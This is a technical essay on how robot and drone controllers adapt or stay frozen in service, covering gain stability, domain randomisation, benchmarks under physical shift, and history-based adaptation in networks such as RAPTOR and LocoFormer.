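The EU AI Act does not forbid learning in service. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Developers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such "feedback loops". A related clause, which EASA quoted in a presentation, calls for developers to examine their data for bias, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". These clauses are worth checking against the amended text, because the EU Council gave final approval to changes in the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

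This wording doesn't fit control loops well. In a closed loop, every output affects the next input, whether or not the controller learns. A check for biased outputs could also easily miss the drifting gain in the scalar example, where the error kept shrinking until the loop became unstable.

The aviation rules do not cover driverless cars, data-centre cooling or chemical plants, and those industries may not have made the same choice. An operator who says that a controller "learns from experience" could mean that the network trains while it runs, or that engineers retrain it from logs and release it again. Telling the two apart requires a list of the stored numbers that change between releases. Drones fall under aviation law, but the FAA accepts more risk for small uncrewed aircraft and considers them ideal for gaining early experience with AI.

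Robot arms trained to imitate human demonstrations come closest to running a purely frozen policy. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority of such policies have no memory or use only the last one or two camera frames. Much of the recent evidence on how frozen policies fail comes from these arms.

### A constant gain cannot drift

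Suppose the controller in the scalar example comes out of training with k = 5 and keeps that value. With u = −5y, the plant equation becomes

dy/dt = −4y + 1

The output settles at 0.25. The error persists, as it does in the adaptive version, but no adaptation rule integrates it into the gain. After a year the gain is still 5, far below the stability limit of 16.2 set by the two hidden lags. A disturbance of size d moves the resting point to d/4 but does not change the stability limit.

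Bursting is impossible for the same reason. In Anderson's example, the factor a − bθ₁ multiplies each deviation. Fixing θ₁ at 0.5 keeps this factor at 0, however little information the measurements contain. A frozen controller does not need persistent excitation because it estimates nothing. This is also true of a large network without memory, however complicated the function it computes.

That rules out parameter drift as a cause of failure, but not instability. A gain of 20 would make the loop oscillate within seconds, though any test would reveal this. A change in the plant is harder to catch. If each of the two lags lasts T seconds, the loop is stable for gains between 1 and

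1 + (2 − T)(1 − 2T)/T

This upper limit on the gain is 16.2 for lags of 0.1 seconds, 6.4 for 0.2 seconds and 4.5 for 0.25 seconds. With a gain of 5, the loop therefore becomes unstable when the lags reach about 0.23 seconds. If the actuator takes five years to wear that far, the operator sees no problem for five years and then a growing oscillation with a period of about two seconds.

On a plot of the output, this failure looks much like that of a drifting adaptive controller, but the remedy is different. Restarting an adaptive controller with its original gain restores stability, at least until it drifts again. The frozen controller will still fail after a restart, so someone has to replace the actuator or reduce the gain.

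### One controller for many plants

Engineers often prepare a policy for such differences through *domain randomisation*, which means training it on many simulated plants with masses, frictions and delays that vary from run to run. This tends to make a memoryless controller cautious, because the same policy has to suit all the plants.

Suppose the lags range from 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. For the fastest plant alone, an engineer might choose a gain of 10, about 60 per cent of the limit, which leaves an error of 0.11. A fixed gain with the same margin on the slowest plant must be about 2.8, which raises the error to 0.56 on every plant, including those that could tolerate a much higher gain. If the plants vary more widely, there may be no gain that works for all of them. A plant with lags of 0.3 seconds needs a gain below about 3.3. If another plant has lags of 0.1 seconds but its uncontrolled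 deviations grow four times as fast, it needs a gain above 4, so no constant gain can control both plants, even though each is easy to control by itself.

Training does not always produce this caution, however, because it usually maximises the average reward, which can be high even if the controller makes a few plants unstable. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, demonstrated this with a simulated robot that presses a peg against a surface with a set force. The stiffness of the surface varied from 1 to 31 between runs. For a controller that only corrected the force in proportion to the error, their stability condition would allow a gain of up to 9 on the softest surface but only about 0.29 on the stiffest. A high gain helps on soft surfaces, and the average reward may not fall much if that gain causes oscillation on a few stiff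 ones.

Song and colleagues trained a network with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and tested it on 8,000 runs at a time. Some runs ended in oscillation, and in others the peg reached its target but later slid away. These failures never exceeded half a per cent of runs, so an ordinary test could easily have missed them. More training made them more common, and under a stricter error threshold their share rose from 0.06 per cent after 5,000 training episodes to 0.85 per cent after 9,000. When training enforced a stability condition, no such failures appeared in the main test.

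Song and colleagues attribute the sliding to the length of the training runs. A policy can earn a high reward by holding the peg near its target for the eight seconds that count, even if the loop's resting point is elsewhere. Their tests lasted sixteen seconds. Parameter drift was not the cause, since the weights were constant. Their network also received the accumulated error as an input, which gave it a simple memory, so it was not a pure frozen policy. The example proves that a well-trained policy can be unstable on some of its own training plants, but they left open how often this happens in practice.

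### What happens when the physics changes

Recent benchmarks measure how often a frozen policy still completes its task under *distribution shift*, when conditions in service differ from those in training. Most of the policies they test are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements.

Until recently, these tests mostly varied what the camera records. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, varied clutter, lighting, textures and table height, which reduced the success rates of two large pretrained policies by 20.8 and 30.1 per cent. Newer policies lose far less under the same kind of variation, between 0.1 and 6 percentage points.

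In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) then varied the physics as well. For most tasks, an object could weigh between an eighth of its normal mass and four times its normal mass, friction could be nearly zero, and the damping of the robot's joints could be half or three times its usual value. They kept only trials that a planning program could complete under the sampled conditions. Five policies succeeded in 77 to 93 per cent of trials with visual variation, but in 32 to 44 per cent when the physics varied too.

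Part of the reason is probably that a full bottle can look exactly like an empty one. A policy without memory starts with the same movement when it receives the same image, although the two bottles may need different grips. The robot can therefore drop the bottle even if its motion never oscillates.

Masses and friction may not explain the whole loss, because Zhang and colleagues varied 13 attributes at once, including the camera position, the size of the objects and the height of the table, which could be up to 8 centimetres lower than usual. They also took the success rates without physical variation from published results instead of remeasuring them.

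*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) isolated the mechanical part better by keeping the scene fixed and changing only how accurately a simulated arm carried out its commands. The simulated errors came from friction, backlash (play between gear teeth), joints that bend under load, and errors in the torque that offsets gravity. The study tested two policies, π0.5 and π0, on 40 tasks with 20 trials each.

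| Condition | Success of π0.5 (%) | Success of π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal simulation | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Heavy payload | 44.1 | 42.3 |
| Friction rising with temperature | 54.1 | 46.1 |
| Backlash rising with temperature | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Worn gears | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| Worn gears and bearings, all joints | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| Worn gears and bearings, three joints near the base | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Worn gears and bearings, elbow only | 55.6 | 43.9 |

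On average, success fell to 49.1 per cent for π0.5 and 41.7 per cent for π0. These figures depend on how much wear and load Lee and colleagues chose to simulate, so they do not predict the failure rate of a real fleet. When the researchers applied the faults to π0 one at a time, the gravity error did the most damage, reducing success to 21.1 per cent. In any given pose, this error pushes steadily on the joints, much like the constant disturbance in the scalar example, which the frozen controller could never fully cancel.

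Two methods of training for robustness helped little. Fine-tuning with random noise on the commands, a form of domain randomisation, changed the averages to 51.0 and 39.8 per cent, a small gain for one policy and a small loss for the other. Training against worst-case disturbances did no better. Neither method reduced performance in the normal simulation by more than about a percentage point, so these results show no sign that the policies became too cautious. The noise was probably poor preparation because random errors partly cancel over many steps, whereas a worn or overloaded joint can keep pushing the arm in the same direction.

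Lee and colleagues also tested two physical arms of the same model, one new and one with a year of use. The frozen policies succeeded in only 38 to 43 per cent of trials, even after fine-tuning on demonstrations from each arm. The average mismatch between commanded and actual movement was 32.9 per cent on the new arm and 35.0 per cent on the older one. With only one arm of each age, this is weak evidence about wear in general, but it shows that the mismatch can be large even on a new arm.

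When Lee and colleagues let a small set of added weights change during operation, success on the physical arms rose to between 71 and 76 per cent. In simulation, the same method reached only 56.6 per cent for π0.5 and 44.2 per cent for π0. Keeping the policy frozen therefore caused a good part of the failures on the physical arms, but most of the loss in simulation remained even with adaptation.

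### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A frozen policy can also fail on exactly the plant it was trained for. A policy that imitates an expert learns only from situations the expert encountered. A small mistake can take the robot slightly outside those situations, where its actions are less accurate, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. Roboticists call this *compounding errors*.

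In a simple example, an expert controls the plant yₙ₊₁ = 1.2yₙ + uₙ with uₙ = −0.7yₙ, which halves the deviation at each step, and never lets the deviation exceed 1. A network trained on the expert's actions copies them within that range, but outside it the network's output stays at 0.7 in the correcting direction, as some networks' outputs do. After a disturbance of 3, the deviation shrinks to 2.9, then 2.78, and takes nine steps to return to that range. After a disturbance of 4, it grows to 4.1, then 4.22, and never returns. The boundary is at 3.5, where the correction of 0.7 exactly balances the plant's growth.

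The network would appear perfectly stable in a test that used only small disturbances. The size of the disturbance made no difference with the constant gain, but a network's response to a given error can change from one region to another, so stability near the target does not guarantee stability further away.

More data can widen the range of situations a policy has seen in training. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on a simulated furniture task, in which an arm picks up a table leg and screws it into the table top. They also ran partly trained policies, found when each failure began, and added the expert's correction from that point to the training data. Three rounds of 40 such corrections mainly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions. They did not stop some policies from repeatedly lining up the leg without ever inserting it.

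### Idling

The repeated alignment instead comes from a lack of memory. Human demonstrators pause and make several attempts to line things up. When they move on depends partly on how long they have waited or how many times they have tried, and a policy can't get that information from two camera frames.

Suppose every demonstration includes a 16-step pause during which nothing in the image changes. The training data then contain 16 nearly identical situations, and in 15 of them the correct action is to keep still. A policy that always picks the most common action will never move again. One that samples actions in proportion to their frequency in the data has a 1 in 16 chance of moving at each step, so it waits 16 steps on average but is still waiting after 48 in about 4.5 per cent of cases. No policy that sees only two identical frames can reproduce the expert's pause of exactly 16 steps,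 because the frames don't show how much of the pause has passed.

Repeated movements cause the same problem. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the arm hovered over the table leg and repeated its approach without grasping it, or switched between two sensible plans until time ran out. Each movement was one the expert might have made, and the plant would have responded well to any plan the policy carried through, although on video the behavior might look like an unstable feedback loop.

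The usual workaround is to have the policy plan a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before using a new image. A sequence that begins in the middle of a pause can include the end of the pause. But the robot gets no camera feedback while it carries out these actions, sometimes for half a second to a second, which reduces the stability margin. In the scalar example without the hidden lags, a controller that measures every 0.1 seconds and holds its action in between is stable up to a gain of 20. If it measures every 0.5 seconds, the limit is about 4.1, so the gain of 5 is unstable. A planned sequence does better than a held action because it can allow for the plant's expected response, but only if the plant responds as it did in training.

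To check that the expert's hidden memory was the cause, Zeng and colleagues programmed an artificial expert that chose its actions using only information the policy also received. Policies trained on at least 200 of its demonstrations worked best when they used a new image at every step. When the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated alignments to this expert, longer sequences of actions without new images became useful again.

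A longer memory removes most of the need for them. Two physical tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, show the effect:

| Frames available to the policy | Actions between new images | Pill task (%) | Bag task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 8 | 75 | 80 |
| 8 | 2 | 90 | 85 |
| 8 | 8 | 60 | 55 |

The policy did better with two frames when it acted for longer without new images, but with eight frames when it used new images often. Eight frames with frequent new images gave the best result on both tasks. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the advantage over the best two-frame policy could be due to chance, but the simulated tasks show the same pattern. With twelve frames, the best result on each task fell back to 75 per cent. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to longer histories requiring more training data.

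## How can a network with fixed weights adapt to a machine it has never controlled?

A memory of eight camera frames helped a robot arm keep track of how long it had waited. A controller can also use a record of past actions and their results to identify the machine it is running. Two drones may produce identical measurements at one moment and still respond differently to the next motor command. A network that receives both the command and the response can distinguish them. Training on a single machine doesn't reward the network for using that information, because the machine is always the same. Engineers therefore train on many machines, so that a network performs badly if it doesn't use its history.

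### The training recipe

The recipe begins with domain randomisation, as for a frozen policy: for each run, the simulator draws a new plant from ranges that the engineers have chosen. The network receives the measurements and its own past actions but never the parameters, and it carries its memory through the whole run. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward, averaged over all plants. The engineers then fix the weights before the network enters service. In symbols, training maximises

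J(θ) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ r_M(sₜ, uₜ) ],  with uₜ = π_θ(o₀, …, oₜ, u₀, …, uₜ₋₁)

where the average E runs over randomly drawn plants M, sₜ is the plant's true state, r_M is the reward, and γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The action of a frozen policy would depend only on the latest observation oₜ. Here it depends on everything since the start of the run. The weights θ are the same for every plant, so the network can treat two plants differently only if their histories differ.

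It matters that training sums the error over the whole run. Take the plant yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + buₙ, where y starts at 1 and b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network should bring y to zero but is not given the value of b. If training counted only the next squared error, the best action would be zero, because an action of size u gives an average squared error of 1 + u². Over ten steps, doing nothing gives a total squared error of 10. A network with a memory can instead apply 0.1, infer b from whether y moves to 1.1 or 0.9, and then apply the action that brings y to zero. The average total is then 1.01. Åström's far-sighted controller disturbed its plant for the same reason. Training can find the test action by minimising the total error, so nobody has to program it.

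*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) extended the sum of rewards over several attempts at the same task, so that a mistake in the first attempt could improve the later ones. *VINTIX II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of later methods to *RL²*. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) transferred a recurrent policy from randomised simulations to a physical hand. Rapid Motor Adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a method for four-legged robots, trains one network to walk with the physical parameters as an input and another to estimate that input from recent measurements and actions, since the true parameters are unavailable outside the simulator.

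*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) follows the same plan but estimates interpretable quantities, such as the robot's trunk mass and each joint's range. The estimator uses the last 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. With it, a 15.7-kilogram robot kept walking with one leg locked, or with a 5-kilogram load, where policies without online adaptation failed. In simulation, this approach also did much better than a policy that mapped history directly to actions. However, an explicit estimate covers only the parameters the designer thought of.

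### RAPTOR: one small network for many drones

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) wanted a single policy for quadrotors (drones with four propellers) of almost any size. They first tried the method unchanged, training a single recurrent policy with reinforcement learning, but saw no sign of convergence, so they split the training into two stages.

A separate teacher policy was trained by reinforcement learning for each of 1,000 simulated drones. The drones were sampled with masses between 20 grams and 5 kilograms and thrust-to-weight ratios (maximum thrust divided by weight) between 1.5 and 5. Each teacher flies only one drone, so it doesn't have to work out which drone it is flying. It also receives quantities that most real drones can't measure, such as the motor speeds and the force of the wind. All 1,000 training runs produced good policies, and together they took about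 34 hours on one laptop.

In the second stage, a single student flies all 1,000 drones in simulation, with no indication of which one it is flying. For every step, the training program calculates what that drone's own teacher would have done, and it adjusts the student's weights to minimise

E ‖ π_θ(o₀, …, oₜ, u₀, …, uₜ₋₁) − π*_M(sₜ) ‖²

where π*_M is the teacher for drone M. The teachers fly for the first ten rounds, and after that the student does all the flying. Its training data therefore include the unfamiliar states that its own mistakes lead to, which protects it against compounding errors. This stage took less than two hours.

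Training by imitation instead of reward means that the student is not rewarded for test actions. It minimises squared error by applying the average of the teachers' actions over all the drones that fit the history so far. In the example with b = ±1, one teacher would apply −1 and the other +1, so the student would apply the average, 0, and never find out which plant it has. Imitation probably works for drones because a drone can't stay in the air without taking informative actions, and because a stronger command always produces more thrust.

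A simplified calculation that ignores motor lag shows how quickly the history can reveal a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio. A level drone with ratio r, running at a fraction f of its full thrust, accelerates upwards at (fr − 1)g, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At half thrust, a drone with a ratio of 2 hovers, while one with a ratio of 4 accelerates upwards at g and, from rest, reaches about half a metre per second in 50 milliseconds. The history also contains information about the motor delay and how thrust grows with the command. It may not reveal the mass, because a heavier drone with proportionally stronger motors can fly in the same way.

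The student network has only 2,084 parameters. Its 22 inputs (position, orientation, velocity, rotation and the previous four motor commands) feed a layer of 16 units, followed by a recurrent layer of 16 gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with a hidden state of 16 numbers. Four outputs control the motors. Even on the smallest drones, the network uses less than a tenth of the available computing power.

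To find out what those 16 numbers contain, Eschmann and colleagues recorded them on 100 new simulated flights for each of the 1,000 drones and fitted a linear formula to predict the thrust-to-weight ratio. On held-out flights, the formula explained about 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.949), with a typical error of 0.22. In the flight they plot, the estimate reaches the right range quickly and then keeps improving. They report no comparable fit to the network's current inputs. That comparison would matter because those inputs include the previous motor commands, and a drone with thrust-to-weight ratio r hovers at 1/r of its full thrust, so near hover the inputs alone are nearly enough to work out the ratio. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) attempts the harder task of recovering a full set of physical parameters from the eight-number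 code of another drone policy.

The physical flights are stronger evidence. The same weights controlled ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, propellers and control software. One had a flexible frame, although all the simulated drones were rigid. On a figure-eight course flown in 5.5 seconds, the average error was 0.20 metres. On the Crazyflie, a small research drone, the error was 0.19 metres, only slightly more than the 0.17 metres for a policy trained for that drone alone.

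Eschmann and colleagues also switched the policy on in mid-air at 4.5 metres per second, with its hidden state reset, and it brought the drone under control. The policy also tracked a course with a mixture of two- and three-bladed propellers, although every simulated drone had four identical ones. When they rested a tool on top of a hovering drone, the drone did not settle at a lower height, whereas it would have under a controller with a constant gain. A memory that only adds up the height error could achieve the same result, so this test does not distinguish adaptation from integral action.

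Another group, Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026), later installed the policy on their own drone without retraining it. In *VLN on the Fly*, it serves as the lowest layer of a system that flies to objects named in a written instruction. The drone reached its target in 13 of 15 flights, and in both failures the camera had lost sight of the target. The average tracking error was 0.33 metres, larger than in the original tests. In one of six further flights among obstacles, the drone stopped a centimetre outside the permitted radius because it had strayed too far from its planned path.

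### Where RAPTOR's adaptation fails

The student's training flights lasted 500 steps, or five seconds. Eschmann and colleagues tested it on courses ten times as long and often flew it for several minutes, until the battery was empty, without noticing any deterioration. Its memory therefore doesn't fail soon after five seconds, but these flights were too short to show whether it drifts over hours.

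Eschmann and colleagues saw slow vertical oscillations on some drones. These drones took their velocity directly from an external motion-capture system, which probably delivered it late. In simulation, delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds reproduced the oscillations. On the real drones, adding a velocity estimate from the on-board accelerometer reduced them substantially. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that the policy estimates a drone's strength from the change in velocity after each command, so a late measurement makes the estimate wrong. This is plausible, but a delay can also make a controller that doesn't adapt oscillate, and their test does not separate the two effects. Under either explanation, the oscillations come from a delay that training left out, which is a classical control problem.

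The range of plants used in training also limits how well the policy can adapt. In a different simulator, the policy flew a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, more than twice the highest value in training. The drone stayed stable and could follow agile courses, but with a substantial height error. When the researchers limited the same drone's ratio to 5, the tracking was excellent. The adaptive gain in the scalar example would keep rising for as long as such an error remained, whatever the plant. RAPTOR's weights encode how to respond to histories like those in training, so the policy may not keep correcting an error when the plant is outside that range.

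The drones in training were also all flat and symmetric, with their arms in an X. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) tries to cover other layouts by giving the network a description of the drone.

The history can also mislead the network when the drone is familiar. The network receives the drone's position and velocity relative to the target, so a target that suddenly changes speed produces the same record as a drone with impossibly strong motors, or a world with stronger gravity. This makes little difference to a memoryless policy, but a network that infers the plant from its history may infer the wrong one. Eschmann and colleagues therefore used randomly moving targets in half of the training flights. The trained policy also followed figure-eights, which it had not practised. Its training still included almost no sudden jumps of the target.

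### LocoFormer: a memory that survives a fall

A drone can reveal its properties while it stays in the air, but a two-legged robot may fall before the network has found out how its legs respond. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, therefore let the network keep its memory after a fall and try again with the same robot. Their objective adds up the reward over k attempts:

J(θ) = E [ Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) r_M(sₜ, uₜ) ]

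Here Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps in all the attempts before attempt i. Discounting continues across attempts instead of restarting, so training counts the rewards of later attempts when it evaluates actions in the first. A fall loses reward, but the total can still be higher if the network learns from the fall how to stay upright. In the trained version, the network practiced for a random amount of time, with however many falls fit into it, and then made a final attempt.

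A program generated about 100,000 training robots, with two or four legs, with or without wheels, and with widely varying joints and masses. The network received no description of the robot's shape. Unlike Eschmann and colleagues, Liu and colleagues trained the network directly by reinforcement learning, which took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

LocoFormer uses a transformer, which keeps a list of results from past steps and calculates how relevant each one is to the current step, whereas a recurrent network has to compress its past into a hidden state of fixed size. The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the list, which is a problem for a robot that adds 50 steps every second. LocoFormer therefore divides the history into segments of, for example, 128 steps. Each layer uses the stored results of the current and previous segments,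 and the previous segment's results already contain information from the segment before it. With six layers, information can come from up to 896 steps back, or about 18 seconds, although only about the last five seconds are available directly.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, each in 1,000 environments with rough ground. The score is the distance covered towards a random goal, scaled so that 1 is the best possible. Averaged by type of robot, the results were:

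| Policy | Five bipeds | Three quadrupeds | Two wheeled robots | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Transformer given the robot's shape, with a memory of 64 steps | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Transformer trained on the test robot itself | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

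Practice helped little on average, because the policy already performed nearly as well as the specialists without it. It helped most on TRON1, a biped without ankles that fell in its early attempts. Its score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. A second test gives better evidence that the network uses several seconds of history. Liu and colleagues doubled the variation in the robots' physical parameters and measured how long each robot stayed upright in a six-second run. With the same weights, all four types of robot stayed upright longer when they had had more practice time.

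The results on physical robots are individual demonstrations, reported without success rates. When one knee of a walking quadruped was locked, the robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. After the lower half of its legs was removed, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before switching to much larger thigh swings. A quadruped on its hind legs fell on the first attempt and walked steadily on the third. The clearest evidence of adaptation is a rolling robot that began to walk when its wheels were disabled and went back to rolling when they worked again, because a single default gait, however robust, would not change in both directions.

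### Why a recurrent network was enough for drones

RAPTOR's recurrent network controlled ten real drones with a hidden state of 16 numbers, while the recurrent network in LocoFormer's comparison scored 0.37. The gap may come from how the networks were trained, so it doesn't show that walking requires a transformer. Liu and colleagues trained LocoFormer's recurrent network directly by reinforcement learning. When Eschmann and colleagues trained RAPTOR's recurrent policy that way, it also failed, and it succeeded only when a teacher supplied the answer at every step.

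A reward measures how well a run went, so training has to determine which of several hundred changes to the hidden state contributed to the result. In a recurrent network, the gradient has to pass back through every intermediate step and tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control, whereas a transformer has a direct connection to each stored step. Training with a teacher makes the problem easier for both networks, because every action comes with its own error.

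Other comparisons fit this explanation. When Li and colleagues trained networks to estimate a quadruped's properties from the known correct values, an LSTM had a slightly lower error (0.020) than a GRU (0.023) or a transformer (0.024). *Memory Without Curation* (2026) found that recurrent and transformer memories succeeded almost equally often in one set of robot-arm tasks (72.8 and 72.7 per cent), and that the recurrent memory did better in another. These tasks test whether a robot remembers events, which is easier to arrange than a test of whether it can identify a plant. Recurrent networks can also control legged robots. *PolyMorph* (2026) uses one GRU for walking robots of several shapes, although it also gives the policy a description of each robot.

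Differences between the machines may account for the rest. RAPTOR's drones share one layout and differ mainly in a few ratios and delays. LocoFormer's robots differ in the number of legs and the order of their joints, so the memory has to hold what each joint does, and there is little time to find this out on a biped. The recurrent network did worst on bipeds. It may also have been too small, but the LocoFormer paper does not give its size. Training a GRU on LocoFormer's robots with one teacher per robot, as in RAPTOR, would answer much of the question.

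### What the fixed weights compute

A network that controls an unfamiliar plant well might be identifying the plant by estimating its parameters, carrying out some general learning rule, or applying a default that happens to suit most plants. Good performance alone does not show which. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish identification from a memorised default on two textbook systems: a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, and the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links.

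Smith and colleagues trained a transformer to copy expert controllers designed for each training plant with full knowledge of its parameters. Each test begins with up to 50 steps in which the plant moves without any applied force. The transformer receives this record as context and then takes control. After each step, its action and the result are added to the context and the oldest entries drop out, so the test measures closed-loop control in simulation.

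With 50 steps of context, the transformer stabilised 86 of 100 new cart-and-pole systems from the training range. However, a fixed controller designed for the average plant stabilised 78 of them, so most of this success needed no adaptation. The acrobot results are stronger evidence of adaptation, since the transformer stabilised 74 per cent of systems and the fixed controller 26 per cent. Partway through training, the network stabilised nothing with one step of context and improved as the context grew to 25 steps, as expected if it was using the context to identify the plant. After longer training, it also stabilised some plants with a single step. One step is too little to determine three unknown parameters, so Smith and colleagues conclude that the network had also memorised a default controller by then. An LSTM did about as well as the transformer overall. On the plants that were hardest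 to balance, which were outside the training range, the transformer did worse with 50 steps of context than with fewer.

The network also can't learn how strongly the plant will react to a push until it applies one, however long the passive context is. According to the equations of motion, if no force acts on the cart, doubling the masses of both the cart and the pole leaves the motion unchanged, but it halves the response to any later push. The classical adaptive controller had the same difficulty with a quiet plant. In these tests, the total mass varied only between 3.1 and 5 kilograms, so a guess in the middle may have been good enough to begin with.

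Some systems that "adapt in context" do so before a run, rather than in a closed loop during it. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) gives a robot-arm policy a record of commands and the resulting movements, so that it can work with an unfamiliar low-level controller. The policy succeeded in half of the trials on types of controller not included in its training. It processes the record only once and would not update it if the arm changed halfway through the run.

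*VINTIX II*, a transformer with 928 million parameters trained on 209 control tasks, can start with expert demonstrations or with an empty context. Given 2,500 steps of demonstrations as a fixed context, it reached more than 75 per cent of the expert's performance in four of ten groups of unseen tasks, a result that measures how well it learns from examples. Polubarov and colleagues also started it with an empty context on the training tasks, and it improved from episode to episode in most groups. This tests adaptation in a closed loop, but on familiar tasks. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) uses one network for a family of linear plants but relies on light fine-tuning for unseen plants, which changes the weights.

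The most exact account of what fixed weights can compute comes from Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*. They consider SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning method that predicts the future reward of each action as wᵀφ. Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the situation and the action, and w holds the adjustable parameters. After n steps, SARSA changes w by the rule

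w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ₊₁ + γwᵀφᵢ₊₁ − wᵀφᵢ) φᵢ

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose φ is always the single number 1, the reward is always 1, γ is 0.5 and α is 0.2. If w starts at 1, the error is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so w rises to 1.1. With repeated updates, w approaches 2, the correct total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on.

Liang and Lai prove that one layer of a simplified transformer can perform this update exactly. Its input has a column for each step, containing φᵢ, γφᵢ₊₁ and rᵢ₊₁, and a last column containing 1 and w. The layer multiplies pairs of columns, and one weight matrix makes the product of column i and the last column equal to the prediction error at step i. Another weight matrix turns column i into αφᵢ. The layer multiplies αφᵢ by the error, averages over the steps and adds the result to w. They prove the same for an actor-critic method,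 which adjusts a policy and a prediction of its reward together.

They also prove that training finds these weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. One condition requires the average of w̃w̃ᵀ over the training data to be at least a positive multiple of the identity matrix, where w̃ is w with a 1 added in front. This has the same form as persistent excitation, but it requires variety in the training data rather than in the signals of the plant in service.

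The proofs cover the update rule, and Liang and Lai tested it separately in a closed loop. The trained network controlled 100 new, randomly generated problems with nine states and four actions each. After every update, the new w determined the actions for the next 20 steps, and those steps became the input for the next update. The rewards closely followed those of ordinary SARSA. These problems are small tables of probabilities, very different from a machine with lags and vibrations. The proofs also leave out softmax, a normalisation step used in standard transformers, and a one-layer version with softmax did not match SARSA in their experiments.

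Liang and Lai's result gives a concrete transformer version of Cotter and Conwell's construction. The adapted parameter is w, which is fed back into the input after each update. Because Liang and Lai trained the network to copy SARSA, their result does not show that RAPTOR or LocoFormer discovered a rule of this kind. The theorems guarantee that the network can apply the rule correctly, but they do not limit how far w can move when the rule runs for a long time on a noisy plant.

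## Can a controller that adapts through its history drift or oscillate?

An adaptive law can drift because it keeps a running total. Suppose noise adds a random amount, typically of size s, to that total at every step, and nothing in the measurements corrects it. After n steps, the total is typically about s√n from its starting point, which is 100 times s after 10,000 steps and 1,000 times s after a million. A controller that uses only its last 50 readings drops old noise along with old readings. It can add up at most 50 of these amounts, so the distance stays near 7 times s however long it runs.

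Whether a recurrent network has a similar limit depends on its design. In a GRU, the kind of network that RAPTOR uses, each number in the hidden state is a weighted average of its old value and a new value between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. The memory cell of an LSTM can leave that range. For example, if it adds 1 at every step for 1,000 steps, it holds 1,000. The network compresses this number before using it, so the controller acts almost the same at 5 as at 1,000, but the cell may need nearly 1,000 steps in the other direction to recover. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the same wind-up in adaptive laws, but here it happens in a network whose weights never change. The transformer that runs an explicit SARSA update has no built-in limit on its parameter either.

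### Bounded memory in an unstable loop

A bounded memory prevents parameters from drifting without limit, but they can still drift slowly within its bounds. Suppose one hidden number h, which cannot exceed 1, sets the gain in the scalar example through k = 10(1 + h). The gain cannot exceed 20, but the loop with its two hidden lags becomes unstable at a gain of 16.2, when h is 0.62. Although no engineer chose the limit on h, it acts like projection with the upper bound set too high.

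The loop can also oscillate without any drift, because the hidden state and the plant respond to each other. Take a memory h and a plant output y that follow

hₙ₊₁ = 0.5hₙ + yₙ,  yₙ₊₁ = 0.5yₙ − hₙ

On their own, the plant's state and the controller's state h each halve at every step. When connected, they oscillate with a period of about six steps, and the swings grow by about 12 per cent per step. If h saturates, the swings stop growing but never die out. If the plant is unstable by itself, its state could keep growing, since a saturated controller may be too weak to bring it back.

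*Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025), a study of robot movements with stability guarantees, makes the same point about connecting stable systems. It adds that *contracting* systems, in which any two nearby trajectories approach each other, can be combined safely. In a feedback loop, however, safety also depends on how strongly the parts act on each other. Both parts of the example contract on their own, but the coupling makes the loop unstable.

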